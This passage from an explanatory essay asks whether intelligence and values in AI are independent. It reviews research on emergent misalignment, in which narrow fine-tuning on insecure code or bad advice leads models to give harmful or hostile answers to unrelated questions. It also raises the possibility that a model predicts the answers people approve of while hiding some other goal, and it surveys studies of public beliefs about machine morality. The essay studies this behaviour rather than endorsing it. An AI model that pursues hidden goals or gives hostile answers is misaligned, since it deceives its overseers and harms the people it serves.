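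The two results conflict only on whether capability makes models more human. In both studies, moral judgements changed in a fairly regular direction as models grew, which suggests that capability and moral judgement are connected under present training. Neither study shows that larger models care more about doing what they judge to be right. The tests have the same weakness as those given to psychopaths, because a model could predict which answer people would approve of and still have some other goal.

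### When narrow training changes a model's values

Some of the strongest evidence for separation comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this broad change *emergent misalignment*. It differs from removing a model's safeguards, because the model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later researchers produced the same effect in models from several companies by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

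*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) indicates how large the effect is. It tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside the subject of their training and collected eight answers to each question.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, out of 1,344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sport | 367 | 27.3% |

Most of the answers were therefore not misaligned. An agent with the final goal of harming people would presumably do so more consistently, unless it was hiding that goal, so it is hard to say that the fine-tuning gave the models a new final goal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions, and that the models' internal activity before the fine-tuning predicted some of this unevenness. The new answers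 thus partly reflected what the models were already like.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier researchers had reported that a little further training could quickly undo the misalignment. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

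These experiments separate goals from capability only if the models stay capable. A model that gives dangerous medical advice may still know the right treatment, or its fine-tuning may have damaged its knowledge of medicine. The rate of harmful answers doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that tests of emergent misalignment can confuse it with a loss of capability. Their test measures capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. They applied it to eight models and thirteen sets of training examples, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways.

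Emergent misalignment shows that a model's size doesn't determine its apparent values, because fine-tuning changes the model's answers while leaving its size about the same. But it also counts against the idea that an agent's goals are a separate list that engineers could replace without changing anything else. When researchers changed how a model wrote code or gave medical advice, its answers about unrelated subjects changed too. Different values might therefore be compatible with the same capability even if nobody can adjust one value at a time.

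### Do people expect intelligent machines to be moral?

Many people seem to assume that intelligence brings morality with it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested for this assumption in nine preregistered studies, mostly with British participants. They report 3,895 participants in total, though the samples in their table add up to 3,913.

In Study 1a, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. The description presented the agent as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants rated the intelligent agents as more moral than the unintelligent ones, and the difference in described intelligence explained about 11 per cent of the variation in moral ratings that the other factors did not explain. They also rated the moral agents as more intelligent.

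In Study 1b, 739 people read about a change in a single agent. The agent was either Tom, who took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, or OmegaAI, which became superhumanly intelligent through a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants rated both as more moral after the change, and the increase was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale. Other participants read that the agent had become more moral, and they rated it as more intelligent.

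These participants might have meant only that a more intelligent agent would know more about morality, which Bostrom could accept. Later studies therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence included understanding moral norms, and motivation included wanting to help others and avoid harm. People expected intelligence to increase both, but competence more.

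Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems are, at present, often closer to human moral judgements. But they attribute this largely to deliberate safety work, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, and not to intelligence itself. This is plausible, because fine-tuning has shown how much later training can matter. But their own studies don't test the explanation, since they were about what people believe. Takemoto's results don't test it either, because most of the models had already been trained to follow instructions. Takemoto did find that, after accounting for size, a model's release date did not predict how close its judgements were to people's, which is some evidence against better safety training as the explanation for the trend. However, 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to reveal gradual improvements. A better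 test would compare models of different sizes before any safety training, although such models often answer questions unreliably.

If Myers and Everett are right, people who trust intelligent machines may be roughly correct for the wrong reason, and so might see less need for the safety work that makes their belief roughly true. However, participants in the last study expected a sudden increase in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.
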